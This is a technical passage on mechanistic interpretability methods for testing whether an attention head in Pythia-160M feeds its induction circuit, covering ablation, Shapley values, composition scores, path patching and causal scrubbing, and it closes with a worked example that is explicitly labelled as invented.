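An experimenter with no established heads to start from can build the set with a greedy search. The search first removes the head whose removal does the most damage, then repeatedly removes whichever remaining head adds the most damage. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* to find heads that copy a domain name or IP address out of a record in the prompt. Their search chose among the 30 heads with the highest single-head scores. It stopped after ten heads, or sooner if the next head would add less than 5% of the damage done by the first.

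Kadir and colleagues compared the result with 20 heads chosen one at a time, using ablation and activation patching. In each of five models, the two sets shared only three to five heads, but ablating either set did about the same damage. They conclude that the causal signal does not depend on the algorithm. The result is less reassuring for anyone judging a single head, because most heads appeared in only one of the sets. They ran each search once per model, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

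Greedy search also handles chains badly. Once it has removed an induction head, removing the previous-token head that feeds it does no further damage, so the search leaves that head out. Similarly, if any one of three heads is enough on its own, removing one or two of them does no damage, which gives the search no basis for picking any of them. Limiting the pool to heads with high single scores, as Kadir and colleagues did, makes this worse because it excludes dormant backups.

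The Shapley value avoids the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives the formula, though it applies it to the inputs of a classifier and not to ablations. For $m$ heads and ablation damage $D$, the value of head $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\left[D(P_k^\pi \cup \{k\}) - D(P_k^\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders of removal and $P_k^\pi$ is the set of heads removed before $k$. With only two heads this comes to $D(A) + \tfrac12 I(A,B)$. Applied to the pairs at the start, the two methods give:

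| Relation | Greedy credit, A then B | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.1, then 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chain | 1.0, then 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.3, then 0.3 | 0.3 |

Unlike greedy search, the Shapley value gives credit to both heads in a chain. But it assigns the same value, 0.3, to substitutes and independent heads, so it doesn't distinguish between them as the interaction was meant to.

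An exact calculation needs the damage for every possible set of heads. A cheaper version, which *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses to decide which heads to prune, keeps only the single and pairwise terms:

$$\phi_i \approx D(i) + \tfrac12 \sum_{j\neq i} I(i,j)$$

That paper computes the terms from the entropy of the heads' attention choices, so its values do not measure damage, but the same shortcut can also be applied to ablations. The shortcut gives zero to each of three interchangeable heads, even though each head's exact value is a third of the damage from ablating all three together.

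For the 144 heads of Pythia-160M, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Runs over the prompts |
|---|---|
| Every head alone | 144 |
| CoAx with the five induction heads as $S$ | 280 |
| Greedy search for ten heads, pool of 30 | 369 |
| Greedy search for ten heads, all heads eligible | 1,395 |
| Every head and every pair | 10,440 |
| Shapley value from 100 random orders | 14,400 |
| Exact Shapley value | $2^{144}$, about $2 \times 10^{43}$ |

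Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds on one GPU to ablate every head of GPT-2 small, one at a time, over 48 prompts. At that speed, ablating every pair of heads would take about three and a half minutes. An experimenter can therefore run anything in the table except the exact Shapley value on a model this small. Running time is a less serious objection to the larger searches than their effect on the model.

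### Large sets and abnormal models

When heads are removed in random order, a given head is removed halfway through on average, so its Shapley value mostly reflects its effect in a model that has already lost dozens of heads. Some methods remove many heads on purpose. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that image information spreads over many heads, and scores each head while ablating 75% of them to reduce the influence of interactions. The results agreed well for all shares above 50%, which shows that the scores are stable. But all of these measurements come from a model missing most of its heads, and a head may do something different when the rest are working.

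Wang's larger ablations show what can go wrong:

- In GPT-2 large, removing a community of 184 heads destroyed 108.5% of the gain, so the model predicted repeated tokens worse than new ones. The loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats.
- In GPT-Neo-125M, a model about as large as GPT-2 small, removing 32 heads destroyed 101.3%. Random sets from the same layers destroyed 97.1%, which makes the result worthless as evidence about that community.
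- In Pythia-2.8B, the community had 443 of the 1,024 heads. The layer-matched controls had to borrow 222 of them and destroyed 90.5%, while random sets from outside the community destroyed 2.9%. The community's own figure of 97.1% looks either ordinary or extraordinary, depending on which control one prefers.

The layer 3 head is therefore best tested in small groups first, with one other previous-token head, then with two or three, and then with the five induction heads. Each joint result should include the loss on ordinary text and the damage from ablating random groups of the same size in the same layers. If ablating those random groups destroys a quarter of the copying, as it did with 25 heads in Pythia-160M, a group of that size is too large to provide much evidence about any one of its heads.

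## Verifying the head by independent means

Joint ablations can reveal substitutes, but like single ablations, they replace a head's output and measure the damage. If the replacement value disrupts later layers, a joint ablation has the same error as a single one. The layer 3 head therefore also needs evidence that doesn't depend on ablation working as intended.

### What makes evidence independent

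A test is independent of the ablation score if it could come out against the head even when the score is high. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $M$ be the claim that the head belongs to the circuit, $S$ its high score, and $E$ a pass on the new test:

$$\frac{P(M\mid S,E)}{P(\text{not }M\mid S,E)} = \frac{P(E\mid M,S)}{P(E\mid \text{not }M,S)}\times\frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(\text{not }M\mid S)}$$

The middle fraction compares how often circuit members pass with how often high-scoring outsiders pass. Suppose one high-scoring head in five is a member, so the odds start at 1 to 4. With invented but plausible pass rates, two tests compare like this:

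| Test | Members that pass | High-scoring outsiders that pass | Odds after a pass | Odds after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second ablation, same prompts | 98% | 95% | 1 to 3.9 | 1 to 10 |
| Attention on new sequences | 80% | 10% | 2 to 1 | 1 to 18 |

Repeating the ablation on the same prompts barely changes the odds that a head belongs to the circuit, because nearly every head that scores high once will score high again. The attention test is far more informative because most heads outside the circuit fail it, although heads in the circuit also pass it less often than they pass a second ablation.

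The fractions for several tests can be multiplied only if the tests don't fail for the same reasons. If two tests use prompts from one template, the template can make both results wrong. It also helps to write down the head's proposed role before testing, because a vague role is hard to contradict. The working hypothesis here is that the layer 3 head is a previous-token head and that Pythia-160M's induction heads use its output in their keys.

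### Attention on new sequences

The test that requires the least compute is a single run of the intact model. If the hypothesis is right, the head should put most of its attention on the preceding token at most positions and in most kinds of text.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, sorts heads into six types by where they attend: the preceding token, the token after an earlier occurrence, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token, or a few tokens back. The sorting uses a ratio called selectivity. For a head that puts a weight $a$ on one target token out of $T$, it is roughly

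$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{(1-a)/(T-1)}$$

Xu writes the denominator as a constant, but the published values are too large for that, so the calculation evidently used the head's actual attention to the other tokens. With 256 tokens, a weight of 0.5 gives a selectivity of 255, and a weight of 0.99 gives about 25,000. Xu requires a selectivity of at least 100 for a previous-token head, which a head can reach with a weight of only 0.28. The weights are easier to interpret than selectivity and belong in any report.

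For Pythia-160M, Xu's strongest previous-token head is L3H2, with a selectivity of 81,792, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.997. Anyone who flags a head in layer 3 of this model should first check whether it is L3H2. If it is a different head, L3H2 is an obvious possible substitute, so it makes sense to ablate both. Xu did not ablate L3H2, so there is good evidence for where it attends but none yet that copying depends on it.

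Classifying a head at a single token position is not enough to verify its role. In a reproduction of GPT-2 small, Xu classified heads at the last token and then at four other positions. Seven of nine previous-token heads and 11 of 14 self-attending heads kept their label at all five positions, so about a fifth of the labels depended on the position.

The kind of text matters too. On random tokens, L3H5 in Pythia 1B has a selectivity of 98 million, with an attention weight above 0.99999. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) found that on sequences such as days of the week, the head put 0.91 of its attention on the preceding token and 0.07 on the current one. Xu was searching for heads that attend to the current token, and L3H5 still ranked first in the model because it attends so little to the remaining tokens that even a weight of 0.07 produced a high ratio.

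No attention test, however, shows what the head writes.

### Reading the weights

The weights show what a head can write and which later heads can read it. They don't depend on the prompts, so if a head has a high ablation score and a strong connection in the weights, an unlucky choice of prompts can't explain both.

The usual measure is the composition score. Let $W$ be the earlier head's output-value matrix, $W_O W_V$, and let $R$ be the later head's query-key matrix, arranged so that it acts on the stream that supplies the keys. Then

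$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the directions in which the earlier head writes most strongly are also the directions that the later head amplifies most.

Wang shows that the squared score is a weighted average:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

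Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the writer's share on its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between them. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an expected squared cosine of $1/d$, because the $d$ squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and all have the same expected value. The shares also sum to 1, so the chance level of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$ whatever the shares are. In Pythia-160M, with $d = 768$, that is 0.0013, which corresponds to a score $C$ of about 0.036.

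However, a score above $1/d$ is weak evidence about any particular pair, because training shifts most pairs away from chance. In Pythia-160M, 50% of head pairs are at least two standard deviations above the chance level for connections into keys, and another 27% are at least two below it. In a model with random weights, only 2% to 3% are that far from chance on either side.

A better comparison is with other pairs the same number of layers apart. Wang uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of those pairs:

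$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

One can check the layer 3 head by comparing its score into L5H0 with the scores of all head pairs two layers apart, and by ranking it among all the heads that could write to L5H0.

A strong composition score still leaves open what passes along the connection. A previous-token head should help the induction head match identical tokens. With $e_a$ and $e_b$ for the embeddings of two tokens, and primes marking the induction head's matrices, the experimenter can compute

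$$s(a,b) = e_a^{\mathsf T}\,W_Q'^{\mathsf T}W_K'\,W_O W_V\,e_b$$

and check whether $s(a,b)$ is usually largest when $a$ and $b$ are the same token. This is only approximate in Pythia-160M. The calculation leaves out the rotation that the model applies for position, and three layers of heads and MLPs change the embeddings before layer 3 reads them.

Even a perfect result shows only that the connection could work. Wang makes the same point about the whole communication map, which includes possible connections whether or not the model uses them on a given input.

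### Restoring the head in a corrupted run

Ablation tests whether copying fails without the head. With activation patching, the experimenter can instead break copying and test whether restoring the head's normal output is enough to repair it.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt in which "cat sat" appears and "cat" comes up again at the end. Save the layer 3 head's output at "sat".
2. Run a corrupted prompt that has "dog" in place of the first "cat". The final "cat" now has no earlier match, so the probability of "sat" should fall.
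3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but insert the saved output at "sat".
4. Divide the recovery in the log-probability of "sat" by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

If the head passes on the identity of the previous token, inserting its clean output should let the induction head find its match again. A head with a high ablation score can fail this test. If the score was high only because later layers rely on the constant part of the head's output, inserting the clean output restores nothing.

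Restoration also responds to redundancy in the opposite way from ablation:

| Arrangement of two heads | Ablate one | Restore one in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No damage | Full recovery |
| Both are needed | Full damage | No recovery |

A failed restoration does not rule out the layer 3 head, because it may need another head to have an effect. Restoring it together with other previous-token heads can show whether it does. A successful restoration shows that useful information passes through the head, but an earlier component may have computed that information, because the saved output contains whatever the head received from layers 0 to 2. As with the jet classifier, the result is also unstable if the corruption hardly changes the model's performance.

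#### Keeping only one head

A more drastic test of sufficiency removes all the similar heads except one. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tried this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* on a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, then repeated one of them, and the model had to give that character's label. The model was right 99.99% of the time.

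When Singh and colleagues ablated the later-layer heads one at a time, only removing the strongest induction head (L1H3, counting layers from 0) made a visible difference, and it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But when they kept L1H3 and removed the other seven, accuracy was still about 98%. Several other heads also did well on their own, even though removing them individually had made no visible difference. Singh and colleagues warn that only testing components by removing them one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss working parts of a network.

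Ablating all 143 other heads in Pythia-160M would break the model. A milder test is to ablate only the other heads that attend to the preceding token. If the model can still copy, the flagged head can supply the induction heads with previous-token information without those other heads.

### Tracing one connection

Restoring a head's output affects every later component that reads it. The hypothesis is narrower, since it names the readers and says that they use the output in their keys. Path patching can test this. For a chosen induction head, the experimenter changes the input to its keys at position $j$ to

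$$x_j - h_j + h_j'$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream on the clean prompt, $h_j$ is the layer 3 head's write there, and $h_j'$ is its write on the corrupted prompt. The induction head's queries and values still come from the clean stream, as do the inputs of all the other components. The experimenter then lets the change in the induction head's output carry through to the logits.

If the hypothesis is right, swapping the write into the keys at "sat" in the "cat sat" prompt should reduce the induction head's attention to "sat" and lower that word's probability. Swapping it into the values should do little, because the induction head should copy "sat" and not the word before it. Swapping it into the queries at the final "cat" should also do little. We would not expect a general disturbance of the stream to act through the keys alone, so this pattern would be strong evidence for the proposed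 role.

The test takes 15 runs over the prompts, one for each combination of the five listed induction heads and three kinds of input. Repeating it for all 12 heads in layer 3 takes 180 runs and provides controls from the same layer.

A weak effect is harder to interpret. A null result counts against a connection to L4H6 or L4H10, but the test leaves out indirect routes to the other three induction heads. Redundancy can also hide an effect. If L3H2 also writes "preceded by *cat*" at "sat", the experimenter has to change what both heads write there at once.

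### Ablating a head while preserving attention patterns

Pattern-preserving ablation tests the same distinction for many connections at once. Olsson and colleagues used it to study induction heads, and Singh and colleagues added a counterpart that preserves values.

1. Run the intact model and save the attention weights of the later heads.
2. Run it again with the earlier head ablated, but force the later heads to use the saved weights.

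If the model still performs well with the later heads' attention held fixed, the earlier head mattered only by influencing where those heads attend. The value-preserving version keeps the later heads' value vectors fixed and lets their attention change, which tests whether the earlier head mattered only through the information that later heads copy.

Singh and colleagues had identified three previous-token heads in the first layer (L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5) from their attention. They then ran both versions on those heads and on the other five in the layer:

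| Heads ablated | Accuracy, patterns preserved | Accuracy, values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The first two rows are a good example of verification. Based on the attention plots, the three heads should matter for matching and hardly at all for copying. The ablations confirmed this, though they could easily have contradicted it. They also showed that the other five heads strongly affect the values, which the textbook account of induction leaves out.

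In the first column, where patterns were preserved, removing five heads oddly did more damage than removing all eight. Singh and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads may also leak into the values and interfere there, which would mean they are not pure examples of their type.

Their single-head results show how easily redundancy can hide a connection. When they ablated one previous-token head at a time, only L0H2 seemed to matter much. When they kept just one head in each layer, L0H2 could support three induction heads, L0H5 could support two and L0H1 could support one. Composition scores for the same model identified the strongest connections but were otherwise much noisier.

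In Pythia-160M, the experimenter can ablate the layer 3 head while keeping the attention patterns of the five listed induction heads as they were before the ablation. If most of the damage disappears, it had been reaching the output through those heads' attention. But this does not show that the layer 3 head supplied useful information. The saved patterns already point to the right token, so they would also repair the damage from an ablation that merely confused the induction heads. The experiment needs two controls, one that preserves the patterns of five other heads from the same layers and one that ablates other layer 3 heads.

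### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is the most demanding test because it covers a whole explanation at once. The experimenter writes down which parts of the computation matter and which inputs each part uses, then replaces the value of every input that is irrelevant under the explanation with its value from a different, randomly chosen prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

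Researchers applied this to the induction heads of a small model with two layers and no MLPs. They set 0% as the performance when those heads received unrelated text and 100% as the intact model's performance. The textbook account makes three claims, and each did worse than one might expect:

| Claim about the induction heads | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Values come only from the token embeddings | 90% |
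| Keys come only from the previous-token head, reading the preceding token | 79% |
| Queries come only from the token embeddings | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The account's recovery rose to 86% once it allowed for matches over the last three tokens and for first-layer heads that mostly attend to copies of the current token.

The 79% is encouraging for anyone testing a previous-token head, because such a head did supply most of what the keys needed. The 35% shows that claims can each be reasonable and together still fall far short of a complete explanation. Failing to recover everything for the layer 3 head would be weak evidence against it, since the standard explanation is incomplete even in a much simpler model.

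Passing causal scrubbing can also be misleading. If an explanation includes every input as relevant, there is nothing to scrub and the score is always 100%, so the score means little without knowing how specific the explanation is. Errors in the explanation can also cancel out, and the score can even exceed 100%. The method's main drawback is the human effort needed to write a precise explanation, which makes it a poor first test for a newly flagged head.

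### When attention and causal role come apart

Xu's study of tasks that combine several steps is the best recent evidence that a head's attention does not reliably predict its role, which makes these tests more necessary. The study used Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. For each task, Xu selected heads by attention pattern, mean-ablated them as a group, and usually compared the result with ten random sets from the same layers.

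The clearest result comes from the greater-than task, in which the model continues a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1432 to the year 14" with a two-digit number above 32. Pythia 1B succeeded on 99.6% of prompts. Xu selected the five heads that attended most strongly from the last position to the starting year's final digits. Removing them lowered the success rate by 68.6 percentage points, while removing random sets of heads did not lower it. Removing either the model's induction heads or its previous-token heads lowered it by less than one point.

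The five heads that mattered could not have been identified from their usual labels. On other text, three of them attend mainly to the first token, two of those only weakly, and a fourth fits no standard type. The fifth, L7H0, is one of the model's three induction heads. A group result cannot verify that each head in the group matters. For example, removing all three induction heads did almost nothing, so L7H0 may have contributed little to the 68.6 points, or the other four heads in the group of five may be able to compensate for its removal. Removing only those four, or only L7H0, would help distinguish these explanations.

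The results for previous-token heads bear most directly on the layer 3 head. Xu removed each model's group of eight or nine such heads:

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Greater-than | 0 | −0.2 | −6 |
| Variable binding | −6 | −32 | −38 |

In the variable binding task, the model reads where two people live and must complete a sentence about one of them. All the heads in these groups share one attention pattern, but the effect of removing them ranges from a near-total loss of the task to a large improvement. In Pythia 1B, removal had no effect on the greater-than task, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the 82-point loss on indirect object identification (IOI).

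The improvement in OLMoE may largely reflect how accuracy was measured. That model ranked the correct name above the other name on 99.6% of IOI prompts, but often gave the highest probability to a word that was neither name. Removing heads could raise accuracy just by making those words less likely.

#### Heads that seem to hurt

Pythia 1B chose the right city on 49% of variable-binding prompts. Removing the five heads that best matched the expected attention pattern, and so seemed like natural candidates for the circuit, raised accuracy to 86%. Removing any one of them alone also raised it, by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token, and Xu suggests that their usual output interferes with the task.

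When Xu excluded heads of that type and selected again, removing the new top five lowered performance by 16 points. But a rule devised after seeing one model's results needs testing on others, and this one failed in OLMo. The newly selected heads there had almost no effect, although three of the original five did help the task.

On IOI, removing the five heads in Pythia 1B that attend like name movers raised accuracy by 7 points. Xu classifies them as mere correlates of the task, but the joint ablation casts doubt on this. Removing the heads that attend like S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 33 points, and removing both groups lowered it by 53. If the two effects were additive, the drop would have been 26 points. The 27-point interaction suggests that the name-mover-like heads do contribute once the other group is gone, as backups would. The logit difference also fell from +4.00 to −0.47,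 so the model came to slightly prefer the wrong name.

Xu finds no two combinations of model and task with the same leading group of heads and a similar effect size, but some of the ratios behind these comparisons are fragile. Removing the name-mover-like heads in OLMoE caused a drop of 18 points, which Xu reports as 34 times the average for random sets. That average was only 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1, so the effect is better described as about 3.4 standard deviations above the random-set average.

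### Replicating the role in other models and runs

Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the head with the same number to do the same job in a different model, or in the same model at another time. Even if the role appears in the same layer of 12 heads, the chance that its number will match is only 1 in 12.

#### Six training runs

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a direct test with a 51-million-parameter model that has eight layers of 16 heads each. Xu trained the model on simple stories six times, each from a different random seed. Some of the texts mentioned a secret code and later asked for it, and all six models learned to retrieve the code.

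Xu looked for the responsible heads without ablating anything. For each head, the method stacks its outputs at the question over 2,000 prompts into a matrix, finds the singular values $\sigma_i$, and computes a participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

This is the effective number of directions in which the head's output varies. It is 1 if the outputs all lie along one line, and $n$ if they spread equally over $n$ directions. It should rise suddenly when a head starts to pass on one of 512 possible codes.

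In one run, the ratio for four heads in layer 0 rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task. Removing them later in training cut retrieval from 84% to 15%, while removing four other layer 0 heads had no effect. The first four also attended to the code at least 42 times as strongly as to an average token, compared with at most 18 times for the other heads in the layer. This is a good example of independent evidence, because the outputs, the attention and the ablation could each have singled out different heads.

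In the other five runs, the method picked heads in layers 5 to 7. A few head numbers appeared in more than one run, but no two runs had the same set.

Xu took the four layer 0 heads picked in the first run and ablated the heads with the same numbers in a second run, where the method had picked heads only in layers 6 and 7. Retrieval fell from 53% to 25%, about as much as when Xu removed the second run's own heads. Xu concludes that both runs use those four layer 0 heads. Since head numbers are arbitrary, a simpler explanation is that the second model needs its layer 0 heads to process the text at all. Removing four random layer 0 heads from it would test this, but the published comparison has random controls only for layers 6 and 7. The result also contradicts Xu's summary figure, which shows one run's heads having no effect in any other run.

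#### Induction across models

The two roles in the induction circuit recur much more dependably than the numbers of the heads that fill them:

| Model | Strongest previous-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (reproduction) | L6H9 | L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8, L8H10 |
| Pythia-160M | L3H2 | L5H0, L8H2 |
| Pythia 1B | L3H5 | L4H4, L7H0, L7H1 |
| OLMo 1B | L11H10 | L2H11, L4H12, L12H8 |
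| OLMoE | L8H10 | L5H10, L7H0, L9H8, L12H14 |

Someone who flags L3H5 in Pythia-160M can't cite the role of L3H5 in Pythia 1B as support. The strongest previous-token head is not always the one that feeds the induction heads. In OLMo, the strongest previous-token head, L11H10, is in a later layer than the induction heads L2H11 and L4H12, so those two must get their information from earlier heads.

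The two induction heads that Xu identified in Pythia-160M are both on Wang's list of five. The studies used different random sequences and different cut-offs, so their agreement is a modest replication. On Xu's measure of copying, removing the two heads reduced correct answers from 94 of 2,000 prompts (4.7%) to one (0.05%). However, the model rarely succeeded at the task even when intact, and Xu lists no control for this pair.

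For the three larger models, Xu also removed the previous-token heads and measured copying. Accuracy fell to 0% in Pythia 1B and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE. The induction account predicts this drop, although the models began at only 1% to 5%. The control figures are identical to those for removing the induction heads, even though the two groups of heads differ in size and layer, so Xu probably reused them. Controls on this task can also vary widely. In another test on Pythia 1B, removing one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, and removing eight further sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%.

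#### Changes during training

Heads can change roles within a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 154 checkpoints each. For each of four tasks, they used a gradient method and kept the smallest circuit they could find that retained 80% of the model's performance. They also used path patching to confirm that the expected kinds of head were present for IOI and greater-than.

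Some heads that performed a function at one point later performed it more weakly or stopped, but other heads took over and the model kept solving the task. The overall algorithm for IOI stayed much the same, and it was also similar in models of very different sizes.

This seems to conflict with Xu's finding that models solve IOI with different kinds of head. That may be partly because Tigges and colleagues compared members of one family, trained on the same data in the same order, while Xu compared three families. Tigges and colleagues also identified name movers as important in Pythia. Xu's joint ablation results are compatible with that, but the results of ablating those heads alone are not.

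Attention heads with the same role can have opposite effects on a task in different models. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads work against the right answer to IOI. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia, because they mainly lower the probability of the wrong name. A head's behavior could therefore replicate across models while its ablation score changes sign.

Results can also stay stable within one run. In Xu's GPT-2 reproduction, the same five heads passed the induction test before and after a switch from one collection of web text to another. But this was an easy test of stability, because the second stage was short and the two collections were similar.

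Pythia's training checkpoints provide another test of the layer 3 head. If the head helped the induction circuit to form, its attention to the preceding token should appear no later than the model's ability to copy. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerge in most of the models soon after about 2 billion tokens, around step 1,000. The nearest checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so this comparison can show that the head developed well after copying began, but not which came first if they appeared close together. Developing late would not rule the head out, since it could have taken over from another head.

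To replicate the result in a new seed or a larger model, the experimenter should look for a head with the same role. This means fixing the criteria in advance and searching all the heads again for one that attends to the preceding token, writes information about that token, and affects copying through the keys of induction heads. Roles like this one replicate under different head numbers, so the layer 3 head's number matters only for the trained model and checkpoint in which it was scored.

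## From flag to verdict for a layer 3 head in Pythia-160M

Anyone who flags a layer 3 head should first check whether it already has a published role. For Pythia-160M, that check doesn't take long.

### Published findings on layer 3

Xu classifies L3H2 as a previous-token head, which seems to be the only named role in the literature for a layer 3 head in Pythia-160M. The classification is based on attention alone, and nobody seems to have published an ablation of L3H2. Xu also suggests that each model has exactly one extreme head of this kind, since L6H9 stood out in a reproduction of GPT-2 small and L5H2 in Pythia-410M. But Xu's figures for Pythia 1B include two heads with a selectivity above a million, so the pattern is doubtful.

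Pythia-160M has previous-token heads besides L3H2. Xu selected the 30 heads whose outputs varied most persistently over training, and nine of them, including L3H2, attend mainly to the preceding token. A flagged head in layer 3 could be one of the other eight.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists heads by their role in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, based on the analysis by Tigges and colleagues. The previous-token head it lists is L2H6, in the layer before L3H2. Xu measured attention on random tokens, while Tigges and colleagues looked for heads that affect one task, so the results don't contradict each other. The head with the cleanest attention pattern may therefore not be the one that a given circuit uses.

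The published lists of induction heads in this model also differ:

| Source | How heads qualified | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Five strongest by attention on repeated random tokens | L4H6, L4H10, L5H0, L5H6, L8H2 |
| Xu | Attention pattern, among the 30 heads with persistently varied output | L5H0, L8H2 |
| *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* | Role in the IOI circuit | L4H6, L4H11, L5H0 |

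Only L5H0 is on all three lists. L4H11 is missing from Wang's five, so ablating those five may leave a working induction head in place.

Two studies of other models are easy to mistake for findings about Pythia-160M. The "Layer 3 heads" that Rivière and Trott ablated belong to Pythia-14M, and their numbering starts at 1. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies `pythia-160m-deduped`, a separate model of the same size that EleutherAI trained on text with duplicate documents removed. A head's role in that model would be a reason to test the head with the same number in the standard model, but not evidence of what the standard model's head does.

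### A constructed case

The rest of this case is invented for illustration, except for results credited to a named study. The flagged head is called L3Hx because someone might cite the invented scores if they were attached to a real head number. It is not L3H2, and it has no published role.

An experimenter zero-ablates each of the 144 heads separately on prompts that contain a list of common words and then repeat it. L3Hx ranks near the top, so the experimenter tests it on new prompts with lists of different lengths. The intact model gives the correct word a typical probability of 0.60 on these prompts.

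| Measurement (constructed) | Result |
|---|---|
| Score on discovery prompts | 0.21 nats |
| Score on held-out prompts | 0.14 nats (95% interval 0.10 to 0.18) |
| Held-out score with mean ablation | 0.12 nats |
| Held-out score with resample ablation | 0.13 nats |
| Other heads scoring at least as high | 3 of 143 |
| Rank in layer 3 | 1st of 12 |
| Score on an off-target task | 0.02 nats |
| Damage from ablating Wang's five induction heads | 3.00 nats |
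| Damage from ablating those five and L3Hx | 3.02 nats |
| Damage from removing L3Hx from those heads' keys only | 0.11 nats |

The score falls by a third on new prompts, from 0.21 to 0.14, which is unsurprising for a head chosen for its high score. The experimenter should report 0.14 as the effect and mention 0.21 only to explain why this head was tested. Removing L3Hx lowers the correct word's typical probability from 0.60 to 0.52, so the model can still copy without it.

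Mean and resample ablation both give scores within the interval for zero ablation, so the effect doesn't depend on zero being an unusual value for this head.

#### Rank among the other heads

Three other heads score at least as high, so the p-value is (3 + 1)/(143 + 1) = 0.028. It needs no correction for multiple testing, because the experimenter chose only one head to test on the held-out prompts. Within layer 3 the p-value is 1/12 = 0.083, the lowest possible with 12 heads. These figures show that L3Hx has an unusually large effect, but they provide little evidence about why.

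The p-value can depend on which three heads rank above the layer 3 head. Suppose all three are on Wang's list. If the experimenter had decided beforehand to leave the five listed heads out of the controls, 138 controls would remain and the p-value would be 1/139 = 0.007. Making that decision after seeing the ranking would just be removing the heads that ranked higher.

#### The off-target task

The off-target task is subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". L3Hx scores 0.02 nats on it. If the median head in layer 3 scores 0.02 nats on both tasks, L3Hx's effect is seven times the median on copying and equal to the median on agreement.

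Tigges and colleagues, however, describe agreement as a task that relies mostly on MLPs and little on attention heads. If no head matters much for agreement, every head will score low, and L3Hx's score of 0.02 is weak evidence that it specializes in copying. The experimenter should therefore check that some heads do score high. Suppose one head in layer 6 scores 0.25. This shows that ablation scores on agreement can reveal a head that matters for the task.

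Tasks that rely more on attention heads have a different problem. IOI and the greater-than task both use induction heads, so ablating a head that helps with copying may well affect them too. A high ablation score on either task would therefore not show that L3Hx is a general-purpose head.

#### The route to the output

The interaction between L3Hx and the five induction heads is

$$3.02 - 3.00 - 0.14 = -0.12$$

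Removing L3Hx increases the loss by 0.14 nats when the induction heads are intact, but by only 0.02 when they have also been removed. This suggests that L3Hx contributes to copying mainly through those heads.

A floor effect could produce the same result, so the experimenter also measures the probability of the same words when the list has not appeared before. Suppose it is typically 0.001, which is 6.4 nats below the intact model. Removing the five induction heads leaves a probability of 0.03, so it could still fall much further.

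The scale could also be misleading. The experimenter can repeat the calculation with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which compare the correct word with all other words combined. Treating the typical probabilities as if they came from one prompt gives an interaction of −0.30, which is also negative. If L3Hx and the induction heads had contributed independently to the log-odds, removing them all would have lowered the log-odds by 3.31 nats instead of 3.02. A real analysis should calculate the interaction separately for each prompt.

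In path patching, removing L3Hx's output from the five induction heads' keys alone raises the loss by 0.11 nats, or 79% of the full 0.14. This is more specific evidence than the interaction, which might still have been −0.12 if L3Hx supplied the heads' values instead. In that case, patching the keys would have done almost nothing.

The remaining 0.03 nats could reach the output through those heads' queries or values, through components between layer 3 and the later induction heads, or through L4H11. The exact size of the remainder doesn't mean much, because effects along different routes need not sum to the total effect in a nonlinear model.

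Upstream heads that belong to a circuit can have low ablation scores, so a score of 0.14 does not rule this head out, even next to 3.00. In Xu's reproduction of GPT-2 small, the intact model copied correctly on 16.1% of prompts. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered this by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of three upstream previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point.

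### The verdict and its wording

The evidence supports this statement:

In the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M, L3Hx is probably an upstream component of the circuit that copies repeated word lists. Removing it raises the loss on held-out prompts by 0.14 nats (95% interval 0.10 to 0.18). About 0.11 nats of this increase passes through the keys of five induction heads.

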